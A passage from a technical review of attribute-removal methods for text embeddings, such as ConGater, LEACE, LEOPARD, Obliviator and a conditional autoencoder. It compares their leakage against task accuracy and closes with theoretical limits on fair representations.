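| Fine-tuning | 84.5 / 66.2 | 80.6 / 93.2 | 98.5 / 63.6 | 98.5 / 22.7 |
| Adapter | 84.3 / 67.3 | 80.0 / 94.0 | 98.2 / 62.8 | 98.1 / 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning, adversary | 84.1 / 61.6 | 80.5 / 83.6 | 98.2 / 52.0 | 98.2 / 24.1 |
| Adapter, adversary | 84.0 / 62.9 | 80.0 / 79.7 | 98.1 / 53.7 | 98.0 / 22.3 |
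| ConGater | 84.8 / 61.4 | 81.4 / 73.9 | 98.4 / 55.4 | 98.4 / 22.2 |

On BERT-Base, ConGater matched or beat every alternative on task accuracy and left the least leakage for three of the four attributes. The exception was gender on PAN16, where the adversarially trained adapter left slightly less leakage but had 1.6 points lower task accuracy. ConGater's small gains over plain fine-tuning, such as 93.8% against 93.6% on PAN16, may be noise or come from its extra weights, which are also trained on the task loss. With the much smaller BERT-Mini, ConGater lost some accuracy on two of the three tasks.

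The RoBERTa results contradict the paper's claim that ConGater leaks less than the fine-tuned baselines for every dataset and encoder. On PAN16, the gender probe scored 52.0% after fine-tuning with an adversary and 55.4% after ConGater, a gap several times the standard deviation of either result. Fine-tuning removed 85% of the probe's margin over chance, and ConGater removed 60%. On BIOS, the two methods were practically tied. The RoBERTa result for age is weak evidence about any method, because plain fine-tuning already left the probe only 2.7 points above chance.

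ConGater reduced leakage most for dialect, but a two-layer network trained to predict dialect from the tweet embeddings still scored 67.5% on BERT-Base and 73.9% on RoBERTa. On BIOS, the probe kept about half of its margin over chance for BERT-Base. In a separate study with its own probes, DAM left more leakage for dialect (73.5%) and less for gender on PAN16 (52.7%).

### Choosing the strength at use

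To test the partial settings, Masoudian and colleagues ran each trained BERT-Base model at a series of ω values and trained new probes at each one. Reusing the probes from ω = 0 would have been misleading, since they might fail only because the coordinates had changed size. For all four attributes, the new probes' accuracy fell continuously as ω increased from 0 to 1, while task accuracy stayed roughly level. The pattern was the same for RoBERTa and BERT-Mini.

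The average stays steady, but many individual predictions change, and more of them change as ω increases. With the gates off, the model classified one female physician as a nurse, and a higher ω corrected the mistake. The prediction for another female physician, whose biography mentions hospital and outpatient work and botox treatments, changed from "physician" to "nurse". Masoudian and colleagues argue that changing ω and watching the prediction makes the model easier to interpret. This is a useful check, but a changed prediction does not prove that the original one relied on gender, because the gates also weaken any other information encoded in the same coordinates.

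At ω = 0, the hate-speech model's confidence was much higher for tweets in African-American English than for those in standard English. With the gate at full strength, its confidence was much more similar for the two groups, but the gaps in true positive rates narrowed only slightly.

In a second experiment, Masoudian and colleagues adjusted the gender neutrality of search results. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to rank passages for 215 queries where gender bias in the results would matter. They added the gates post hoc, with a removal loss that rewarded the model for ranking neutral passages higher. They measured ranking quality by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant passage is always at the top and 0.5 if it is always second. The neutrality score depends on how many gendered words the top ten passages contain, and is higher for more neutral results.

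| Method | Ranking quality | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0 | 0.234 | 0.904 |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 5 | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 20 | 0.079 | 0.972 |
| Adapter, λ = 20 | 0.023 | 0.965 |
| ConGater, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |

ConGater at full strength kept more than twice the ranking quality of fine-tuning at almost the same neutrality. It also did better in the middle of the range, at ω = 0.8. The four ConGater rows come from one trained module, while fine-tuning needed a separate training run for each row.

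In these results, neutrality did not rise linearly with ω, although Masoudian and colleagues describe the control as linear. Moving ω from 0 to 0.4 produced 21% of the total gain in neutrality, and moving it from 0.8 to 1 produced 42%. That last step also caused 61% of the total loss in ranking quality. An operator therefore has to measure the effect of each setting rather than infer the amount of removal from ω.

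Such a setting is useful because, as *You Only Debias Once* (2025) points out, the stakes of one task can differ between people and regions have different fairness laws. For tabular and image data, the method learns a line between two sets of weights, one for the most accurate model and one for the fairest, and the user can pick any point on the line. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes the usual choice between adjusting a finished model's outputs, which is flexible but tends to lose more accuracy for the same fairness, and building fairness into training, which is more efficient but requires retraining for every new trade-off.

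Modules built for other purposes can also work at strengths not used in training. *LARA* (2026) adapts a language model, mostly to Python code, by adding corrections, scaled by an adjustable number, to its internal vectors. As that number rose from 0 to 1, the model's prediction error moved steadily from the original model's level to the adapted model's. Beyond 1, modules stacked across many layers overshot more than a single module did. ConGater avoids that risk by limiting ω to 1, since a higher value could make some gates negative.

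### Two gates at once

Masoudian and colleagues controlled gender and age together by multiplying the two gate vectors, each with its own ω. If both gates scale a coordinate to 0.12 of its size, the combined gate scales it to 0.014 of its size. Because the gate values are positive, their product cannot reverse a cue's sign, whereas the sum of two ModDiffy modules can.

Masoudian and colleagues' only test used BERT-Mini on PAN16. Task accuracy held up as the two settings changed, and leakage of both attributes generally fell. But changing the setting for one attribute also changed how well probes predicted the other, which they attribute to correlations between gender and age. One of the combinations with the least leakage overall had the age gate at full strength and the gender gate at only ω = 0.1, where it has 14% of its full effect. Setting both gates to full strength is therefore not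 necessarily the best choice. They call these results preliminary.

### Deleted or harder to extract

A sigmoid gate's output never reaches zero, so the gate never erases a coordinate completely. If a gate multiplied one coordinate by 0.12 for every text, an attacker could recover the original values by dividing by 0.12. Many probes undo this scaling automatically by standardising their inputs, subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

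ConGater's gates, however, differ from text to text, so they can remove information without reaching zero. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 2 for women's biographies and 1 for men's. A gate that gives 0.25 for an input of 2 and 0.5 for an input of 1 turns both into 0.5, and no probe can tell them apart. The two outputs match only at full strength (ω = 1). At ω = 0.4, the gate values are 0.64 and 0.76, the outputs are 1.27 and 0.76, and a new probe identifies gender every time. But in real embeddings the groups overlap, so moving them closer together can lower a probe's accuracy gradually, as it did in the experiments.

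A gate multiplies each dimension by a positive number, which keeps the sign. If women's biographies were at −1 in some dimension and men's at 1, no gate could merge them. The signs in ConGater's final embedding are therefore always those of the last block's output. The last gate cannot remove gender information from these signs, but earlier gates might, because they can change the last block's output.

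Even where merging is possible, it requires exact weights, and training is more likely to end near those weights than exactly on them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a general result of this kind for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right networks behind most chatbots. If the network's components are smooth functions and training starts from random weights, two different texts get different final vectors with probability one. They found no two texts with the same vector in billions of comparisons across six language models.

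Such an embedding identifies its text uniquely, so in principle it retains every clue to gender that the text contains. Removal would then have achieved nothing as measured by mutual information. The theorem does not cover BERT-type encoders or adversarial training, but the gates are smooth functions, so adding them gives no reason to expect exact deletion. In practice, much depends on how hard the clues are to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues can efficiently reconstruct a text from the vectors for every word position, but they leave open how to do so from the final vector alone.

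If removal mostly makes information harder to extract, its measured success depends heavily on the probe. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) show how much the probe can matter for face embeddings. In one version of their removal method, the classifier they trained against had a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8% for gender, while a new network reached at least 62.2% on the same models. The method can also make a classifier fail by squeezing all embeddings close together. A deep network trained on such embeddings, without standardising the inputs or weighting the classes equally, assigned every face to the larger group.

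They therefore standardise all inputs to their neural probes, which undoes any fixed positive scaling of the coordinates, and report the best result from four types of probe. Masoudian and colleagues evaluated ConGater less rigorously, using one type of probe, and do not mention standardising its inputs. If a gate shrinks a coordinate to 12% of its size, the probe needs weights about eight times as large to use it equally well, and it may not reach those weights in 30 epochs. A better probe might therefore find more leakage than the reported scores show.

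### Gates for selected texts and attributes

Several methods from 2026 use the gate to decide whether a text needs treatment at all, a decision that the DAM and ModDiffy studies left to the operator. *Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias in language models, compares each input with a collection of texts related to stereotypes. If the input is similar enough to at least one of them, the system switches on a removal adapter at full strength. Otherwise, it uses the original model. This rule protects unrelated tasks from side effects, but the adapter would stay off for a biography that reveals gender without resembling a stereotype.

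*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match. The method compares the best match for each query with reference examples of the protected groups. If the match appears to depend on gender or another protected attribute, the method applies a correction. Otherwise, it only tries to improve the match.

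Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, kept graded gates but applied them to whole directions in the embedding instead of single coordinates. For each attribute, they compute a projection *P*, which removes directions that a linear probe could use to predict it. A first gate then mixes these projections:

*h\** = *h* + α₁(*P*₁*h* − *h*) + α₂(*P*₂*h* − *h*) + …

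The weights α depend on the user's prompt and add up to 1. A second gate, a sigmoid, controls how much of a small trained correction the model adds to recover useful information. The gates are trained only on the recommendation loss, which does not directly reward hiding an attribute.

Because the weights add up to 1, fully removing one attribute means not removing the others. With three attributes and equal weights, each projection acts at one-third strength, so a direction that only the gender projection removes keeps two-thirds of its length. The module sits after every attention block, so the shrinking accumulates across the network, but it has the same weakness as any gate that doesn't reach zero. With a single attribute, the weight is always 1, so the gate can't adjust how strongly the attribute is removed.

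The table gives results for film recommendations with a Llama model of about one billion weights. Accuracy is how often the right film ranked first among 100 candidates. To measure leakage, Cui and colleagues trained a probe and computed its AUC for each group, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random member above a random non-member. They report the average distance from 0.5 (chance) in percentage points.

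| Attributes removed | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 17.8 (average of three) |
| Gender | 39.7% | 0.90 |
| Age | 38.2% | 0.60 |
| Occupation | 38.6% | 1.70 |
| All three | 56.1% | 0.17 (average of three) |

Removing one attribute reduced accuracy by about 19 points, but removing all three reduced it by only 2. This may be because the gate applies a single projection at full strength but divides that strength when there are three, although weaker projections should also leave more leakage, and leakage was lower when all three attributes were removed.

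The leakage scores are also suspiciously close to zero. The dataset has about 6,000 users, so a probe that had learned nothing would typically miss 0.5 by at least half a percentage point through chance. In a second recommendation test, the reported leakage for age was 0.00 across seven age groups. A probe gets that result if it gives every user the same score. This suggests that some of these probes failed to train, like the network that assigned every face to the larger group.

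## Erasing the attribute from finished embeddings

Post-hoc erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and modifies the finished embeddings, whereas adversarial training, removal modules and gates all change how the encoder computes them. An operator computes the embeddings once, trains a function to remove the attribute from them, and passes only the function's output to the task classifier or to other organisations. This works even if the operator cannot retrain the encoder, and most versions need attribute labels but no task labels.

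The simplest of these functions are linear. They can hide an attribute completely from linear probes, but nonlinear probes still recover it almost as well as before. Nonlinear methods from 2025 and 2026 bring leakage from BERT embeddings close to chance, but they differ widely in how much task accuracy they lose.

### Nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out* (2020). The first step is to train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embedding *h*. The classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts "woman" if θ · *h* is positive and "man" if it is negative. The method then subtracts the part of *h* that lies along θ, a step that Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, write as:

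*h′* = *h* − (θ · *h* / θ · θ) θ

Afterwards θ · *h′* is zero for every text, so this classifier can no longer tell women from men. The table shows this step for four invented biographies with two-dimensional embeddings. By symmetry, the best classifier has θ = (1, 2), so θ · θ = 5.

| Biography | *h* | θ · *h* | *h′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (3, 1) | 5 | (2, −1) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | −5 | (2, −1) |
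| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | 5 | (−2, 1) |
| Male surgeon | (−3, −1) | −5 | (−2, 1) |

Women and men in the same occupation now share an embedding, while nurses and surgeons remain far apart.

With real embeddings, a new classifier usually finds another direction that predicts gender, so the method repeats both steps until linear classifiers do no better than chance. Each round removes a dimension. In the example, a second round would move all four biographies to (0, 0) and destroy the occupation information too. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) applied the method to 300-dimensional word vectors, and only 210 dimensions were left.

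### LEACE

One round is often too little because θ need not point in the same direction as the difference between the groups' average embeddings. Subtracting along θ then leaves some of that difference in place. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that removes the whole difference at once. For two groups it is:

*h′* = *h* − [δ · Σ⁻¹(*h* − μ) / δ · Σ⁻¹δ] δ

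Here μ is the average of all embeddings, δ is the average for women minus the average for men, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary, individually and together. The fraction in brackets estimates how far a text's embedding lies towards the women's side, and the formula moves the embedding back along δ by that amount. The formula maps each group's average embedding to μ, so women and men end up with the same average. In the four-biography example, the embeddings vary equally in all directions, and LEACE gives the same result as nullspace projection.

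Making the average embedding the same for each gender guards gender against every linear probe. LEACE changes the embeddings less than any other linear map with this guarantee, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. For two groups, it removes one dimension, leaving 767 of BERT-Base's 768. The guarantee is exact only for the texts used to compute the averages, because the averages will differ slightly on new texts.

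### What nonlinear probes still find

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of BIOS biographies. A nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 99.4% to 98.6%, and occupation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.8%. In Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's tests, nullspace projection removed only slightly more gender information, leaving gender accuracy at 94.9%, and lowered occupation accuracy from 80.9% to 77.8%. Gender accuracy before erasure is much higher here than the roughly 67% in the studies of adapters and gates, probably because these biographies still contain pronouns.

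Iskander and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes on GloVe word vectors, which they labelled male-biased or female-biased. R-LACE trains a linear projection against a linear adversary. The last two methods in the table are attempts at nonlinear erasure.

| Method | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nullspace projection | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
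| Kernelized concept erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

For example, in the four-point embedding from the section on probes, women's texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups already have the same average, so LEACE leaves the embedding unchanged, and a nonlinear probe can still identify the gender of every writer.

Linear erasure can also be applied to nonlinear features of the embedding, but a nonlinear probe may still recover the attribute. Kernelized concept erasure takes this approach, using a kernel to represent a large set of features. In the four-point case, one could add the product of the two coordinates as a third feature. This product is 1 for women and −1 for men, so linear erasure would set it to zero. But the first two coordinates would remain, and a nonlinear probe could multiply them again.

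Akbari and colleagues explain that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against linear predictors in that space, and an attacker can apply another nonlinear function to the erased features. They note that the erasure would guarantee independence from the attribute only if the features were roughly normally distributed. In the GloVe test, the kernel method left slightly more leakage than either linear method. Iskander and colleagues add that the kernel method can fail even against an attacker who uses the same kind of kernel with different settings.

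The paper's own method, gradient-based projection, trains a small neural network *f* whose output is positive for one gender and negative for the other. It then moves each embedding towards the boundary where *f* is zero, using *h′* = *h* − *f(h)* ∇*f(h)* / ‖∇*f(h)*‖², and repeats the process with a new network. If *f* is linear, this is nullspace projection. Gradient-based projection removed far more gender information than the other methods in the table, but gender could still be predicted with 69.9% accuracy, well above chance.

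Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's method, FaRM, trains a network to make the embeddings within each gender as different from one another as possible, so that women's embeddings no longer resemble each other more than they resemble men's. FaRM measures the variety in a group by the number of bits needed to describe its vectors to a fixed precision. On BERT embeddings of BIOS, it lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 55.6%, close to the 53.9% achieved by always guessing the larger group, but occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 55.8%.

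### Trade-off curves and LEOPARD

FaRM hides gender much better than nullspace projection but loses much more occupation information, so one pair of scores per method doesn't show which is better. Researchers can instead run each method at several strengths, plot task accuracy against leakage as a trade-off curve, and compare the methods' accuracy at equal leakage.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, produces such a curve by varying how many dimensions a projection keeps. LEOPARD discards directions, as nullspace projection does, but chooses them to match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. To keep *r* dimensions, it uses the projection *P* = *UUᵀ*, where *U* is a matrix with *r* columns, and trains *U* on the sum of two losses. The first is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the projected embeddings of women and men. The second, ‖*UᵀU* − *I*‖²,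 keeps the columns perpendicular and of length one. Without this second loss, training could lower MMD by shrinking all the embeddings to a point.

MMD worked poorly as a removal loss in ModDiffy, which estimated it from batches of 64 texts. Finished embeddings take little compute to process, so LEOPARD can compare 8,192 biographies at once, which gives a much less noisy estimate. But MMD alone still removed strong linear signals poorly, so Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend a cascaded version that first applies a form of LEACE. With 150 dimensions, adding this first step lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 82.1% to 55.9%.

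The table gives points on the trade-off curve for the cascaded version on BERT embeddings of BIOS. Chance for gender is 53.5%.

| Dimensions kept | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

With LEOPARD, reducing the embeddings from 768 dimensions to 250 removes 86% of the gender probe's margin over chance and lowers occupation accuracy by 9.9 points. Going from 150 dimensions to 50 lowers the gender score by only 1.8 points but occupation accuracy by another 11.4. In the same tests, FaRM scored 58.8% for gender and 55.6% for occupation, far below LEOPARD's trade-off curve.

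FaRM did better than LEOPARD on DIAL, where it lowered the dialect probe's accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Among the cascaded versions of LEOPARD, the lowest dialect accuracy was 57.2%, with sentiment accuracy at 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weaker result to its use of a projection, which can only remove whole directions. If dialect is encoded nonlinearly, LEOPARD has to remove many directions, along with any other information they contain.

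### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator changes the embeddings with a series of small neural networks. It measures the remaining dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also served for the permutation tests described earlier. For *n* texts, the estimate is:

HSIC = trace(*KHLH*) / *n*²

*K* contains the similarity between every pair of embeddings, *L* the similarity between every pair of attribute labels, and *H* subtracts the averages.

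HSIC is 0.05 for the four-point embedding, using the same Gaussian kernel as before and a label similarity of 1 for the same gender and 0 otherwise. This is one eighth of the MMD value of 0.40, and the ratio is the same for any embedding when the two groups are the same size. For gender, LEOPARD and Obliviator therefore try to reduce essentially the same quantity, but they differ in how they can change the embeddings and how they preserve other information.

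To preserve other information while lowering HSIC, each round of Obliviator has two steps:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer to lower the HSIC between its output and gender. At the same time, raise the HSIC between its output and both the original embedding and the embedding that entered this round. If task labels are available, raise the HSIC with those too.
2. Find functions of the network's output that correlate as strongly as possible with the information worth keeping but not at all with gender. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no further training. The values of these functions are the embedding that enters the next round.

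The second step makes it easier for the next network to preserve the useful information. Running new probes after each round produces the points of a trade-off curve.

Akbari and colleagues also tried to erase gender with a single network, without the second step. Accuracy for gender and occupation fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated before gender reached chance. When the network had four hidden layers, neural probes scored at chance, but a support vector machine still recovered gender about 80% of the time. The embedding still contained gender, but the neural probes had failed to learn it. After the second step reduced the number of dimensions, they did about as well as the support vector machine.

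To guard against this, they scored every method by the best of ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines). The earlier methods they tested included nullspace projection, FaRM and Adversarial Scrubber. On embeddings from a BERT fine-tuned for the task, the most effective of these left the best probe 12 points above chance on DIAL mention, 13 on DIAL sentiment and 14 on BIOS. On embeddings from the original BERT, the corresponding figures were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator brought the best probe close to chance in all these settings.

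The last few points of gender accuracy take the longest to remove. Without task labels, Obliviator ran for about 4,400 seconds on the fine-tuned BIOS embeddings, and it spent about 4,200 of those lowering gender accuracy from 63% to chance.

### Task labels and skewed samples

Obliviator keeps more task accuracy at a given level of erasure when it has task labels. Without them, it preserves whatever is prominent in the original embedding, which may not be what the task needs. It erased dialect from both DIAL datasets with little loss of task accuracy when it used task labels and fine-tuned embeddings, but the loss was clearly larger when it used no labels and embeddings from the original BERT.

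Akbari and colleagues tested labels and fine-tuning separately on the mention task. Each preserved accuracy well on its own. Fine-tuning does this by making the task information more prominent before erasure starts. On BIOS, labels made less difference to embeddings from the original BERT. Akbari and colleagues suggest that information about 28 occupations is prominent enough to survive without labels, while a yes-or-no label such as "mentions a user" is a weaker signal. Labels still helped on BIOS in the late rounds. However, an embedding preserved for one task may be less useful for others.

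In this test, Akbari and colleagues erased dialect from DeepMoji embeddings without using sentiment labels. The 50% sample is balanced, and the 80% sample has the same 80/20 imbalance as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. The table gives sentiment accuracy at several points on each sample's curve, which is lower when the sample is skewed.

| Dialect probe | 50% sample | 60% sample | 70% sample | 80% sample |
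|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Lowering the dialect probe's accuracy to 55% reduces sentiment accuracy by less than one point in the balanced sample and by 14.6 points in the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly the embedding depends on dialect. In a skewed sample, sentiment predicts dialect, so hiding dialect also hides some of the sentiment information.

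Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report a better result for FaRM on an 80% sample, with 63.5% for sentiment and 52.1% for dialect. But they used a single standard neural probe, which may have missed some leakage and so exaggerated FaRM's advantage.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues (October 2026) object to the way Obliviator preserves information. HSIC depends on the kernel and on the scale of the embedding. Multiplying every coordinate by a tiny number loses no information, but it makes all the embeddings nearly identical under the kernel and pushes HSIC towards zero. Obliviator normalises its embeddings, which prevents this failure, but a high HSIC still doesn't guarantee that the embedding retains as much information as possible.

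They use reconstruction instead. An encoder *e* turns the original embedding *h* into an erased embedding *h′* of 512 numbers. A decoder *d* then tries to rebuild *h* from *h′* and the gender label *z*. Both train together on one loss:

‖*h* − *d(h′, z)*‖² + λ · HSIC(*h′*, *z*)

The decoder gets gender from the label, so *h′* doesn't need to contain it. Leaving out anything else makes the reconstruction worse. After training, the operator needs only the encoder, which works on new texts without a gender label. There is no adversary, so both networks are trained to minimize the same loss.

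In the four-point example, the encoder could keep just the first coordinate. That coordinate is 1 as often as −1 for both women and men, so it carries no information about gender. The decoder can restore the second coordinate by copying the first for women and reversing its sign for men, so the erased embedding has lost only the information about gender.

Simai and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the decoder reconstructs *h* perfectly and *h′* is statistically independent of gender. No classifier can then predict gender from *h′* better than chance, and no other function of *h* that is independent of gender contains more information about *h*. The mutual information between *h* and *h′* reaches its highest possible value, H(*h* | *z*), which is the uncertainty about the embedding that remains once gender is known.

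The protection against every classifier follows from the second condition, so the new part of the theorem is that erasure can remove the attribute without losing other information. The theorem does not show that training will meet either condition. The permutation tests on DIAL suggest that it did not, since they still detected dependence on dialect in samples of 5,000 tweets.

The theorem also assumes that gender and some remaining content *u* together determine the embedding, and that *u* is independent of gender. These conditions cannot both hold in BIOS, because occupation is part of *u* and is correlated with gender.

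Simai and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulation where the content consisted of three numbers and the attribute had four values. They made the attribute depend more and more on the first number. A probe on the erased embedding stayed near chance throughout, even when the first number fully determined the attribute. The embedding gradually lost information about the first number but kept almost everything about the other two. When the assumption fails, the method therefore still seems to remove the attribute and to lose little besides the content tied to it, at least in a small artificial case where that content is confined to one number.

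On BERT embeddings of BIOS, the autoencoder kept about 74% occupation accuracy without using occupation labels, compared with about 80% before erasure. Gender accuracy was then about 56%, where chance is 53.7%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept about 56% occupation accuracy without occupation labels and about 61% with them. The autoencoder also did better on embeddings from larger language models.

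The results on DIAL were closer. For sentiment, the autoencoder kept more task accuracy at low leakage than Obliviator did, with or without task labels. For mentions, the autoencoder clearly beat Obliviator without task labels but only matched the version with task labels.

Operators can adjust the strength of erasure by changing λ or the length of training. With λ = 5 on BIOS, the scores were 60.4% for gender and 76.3% for occupation after 200 passes through the data, and 54.7% and 72.3% after 500. Simai and colleagues estimate that 500 passes take about 550 seconds, compared with about 1,500 seconds for 15 rounds of Obliviator without task labels on the same hardware.

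The lead over Obliviator on BIOS is too large to be noise, but it comes from one study whose authors ran Obliviator themselves. Other evaluations are hard to compare with it. Saillenfest and Lemberger used weaker probes and averaged the scores of five runs. In their tests, LEOPARD kept 65.5% occupation accuracy at nearly the same gender score, which would put it ahead of both versions of Obliviator. With stronger probes, Simai and colleagues found that LEOPARD either leaked more than the autoencoder or lost more occupation accuracy.

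The decoder can also switch the gender in an embedding. Given the erased embedding of a woman's biography and the label "man", it produces the embedding that a similar biography of a man might have. A gender classifier trained on ordinary BERT embeddings classified 99.9% of these switched embeddings as men's, and an occupation classifier was still right 78.2% of the time.

Simai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could undo such a change. They took a language model's internal vectors for toxic and harmless prompts and switched the toxic ones to harmless, using either an autoencoder or a competing method that shifts and stretches the vectors so that the averages and covariances of the two groups match. New probes recovered toxicity with 77.1% accuracy after the autoencoder and 71.3% after the competing method. But an attacker who knows the competing method's formula can reverse it exactly,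 and probes then reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors. The autoencoder compresses each vector into 512 numbers and has no exact inverse, so its score stayed at 77.1%.

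## Why removal can cost task accuracy

In experiments so far, removing gender or dialect sometimes left task accuracy unchanged and sometimes lowered it by ten points or more. These losses have three causes. First, if the correct answers differ between women and men, no method can hide gender completely and still get every answer right. Second, if the same features of an embedding encode both the task and the attribute (entanglement), erasing the attribute from the finished embedding also erases part of the task information, although a retrained encoder might separate the two. Third, some methods delete task information unnecessarily.

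### When the correct answers differ between groups

Suppose the task is to decide whether a biography describes a nurse. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the correct answer is yes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derived a minimum number of errors from the base rates alone. Their proof has two steps:

1. Let *p* be a group's base rate and *q* the share of the group that the classifier calls nurses. The error rate in that group is at least |*p* − *q*|. If 80% of the women are nurses and the classifier calls only 50% of the women nurses, it must miss at least 30%.
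2. If the embedding contains no information about gender, *q* is the same for women and men. The two error rates then add up to at least |*p*(women) − *q*| + |*q* − *p*(men)|. This is never less than the direct distance between the two base rates.

The result is:

error(women) + error(men) ≥ |*p*(women) − *p*(men)|

If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the embeddings contain no information about gender, a classifier that predicts who is a nurse has error rates for women and men that add up to at least 60%. With equal numbers of women and men, the average error is at least 30%, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%. The table gives the lowest possible error rates for several values of *q*.

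| Share called nurses | Errors, women | Errors, men | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 80% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

A classifier given only each person's gender would do better than this, because labeling every woman a nurse and no man a nurse is right 80% of the time.

Removal limits overall accuracy less when one group is small. Suppose 90% of the people are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A classifier that calls 80% of each group nurses can reach 94% accuracy, but it misclassifies 60% of the men. Whatever the group sizes, a classifier that calls the same share of each group nurses has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, here 30%, for at least one group.

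Zhao and Gordon also cover incomplete removal. If the best possible probe identifies gender with a balanced accuracy of 55%, the shares of women and men that a classifier labels as nurses can differ by at most 10 points. The error rates for women and men then add up to at least 50%, and the highest possible accuracy for groups of equal size rises from 70% to 75%. Each further point of the probe's balanced accuracy raises this limit by one point.

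This can be checked on Elazar and Goldberg's unbalanced sentiment data, where 80% of the tweets in one dialect group were positive and 20% in the other. With one adversary, sentiment accuracy was 76.8%. If the test tweets had the same imbalance, as the high accuracy suggests, the encoder cannot have hidden dialect, because the sentiment predictions alone must have revealed it with at least 56.8% accuracy. This is consistent with the 60.6% that the new probe achieved.

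The bound does not explain every loss in accuracy when groups have different base rates. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on census data in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000 a year. If the training removed gender perfectly, the error rates for men and women would have to add up to at least 19.7%, the difference between those two shares.

| Weight of the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
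|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Zhao and Gordon correctly describe these results as consistent with their theory, but the theory did not require the errors to rise. The errors were already well above the theoretical minimum without an adversary. The last increase in the adversary's weight added 6.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points, so most of that added error probably came from the training method.

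If both groups have the same base rate, the bound is zero. Elazar and Goldberg's main experiments used data balanced in this way, and their encoders still lost about two points of task accuracy when the adversary targeted gender or age, so unequal base rates cannot explain the loss.

Balancing the data removes the conflict only in the balanced sample. In the original BIOS data, for example, occupation still reveals something about gender. More generally, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that an embedding cannot guarantee equal rates of positive decisions in every population unless it allows only constant decisions.

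### When the embedding mixes task and attribute

Entanglement can reduce task accuracy even in balanced data. Suppose a dataset has equally many female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons, and the embedding is a single number that adds 1 for a nurse and 1 for a woman. Male surgeons are at 0, female nurses are at 2, and female surgeons and male nurses are both at 1. An occupation classifier can score 75%, because it is always right at 0 and 2 and right half the time at 1.

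Women are at 1 or 2 and men at 0 or 1, so a function that hides gender has to treat 0 and 2 alike. Nurses are also at 1 or 2 and surgeons at 0 or 1, so the same function makes the two occupations indistinguishable, and accuracy falls to 50%. However, the base-rate bound is zero here, and an encoder retrained on the biographies could store only occupation and lose no accuracy.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) asks how much information about an embedding *h* can survive if the erased version *h′* reveals nothing about gender *z*. Because the erasure function sees only *h*, the information splits into two parts:

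I(*h′*; *h*) = I(*h′*; *z*) + I(*h′*; *h* | *z*)

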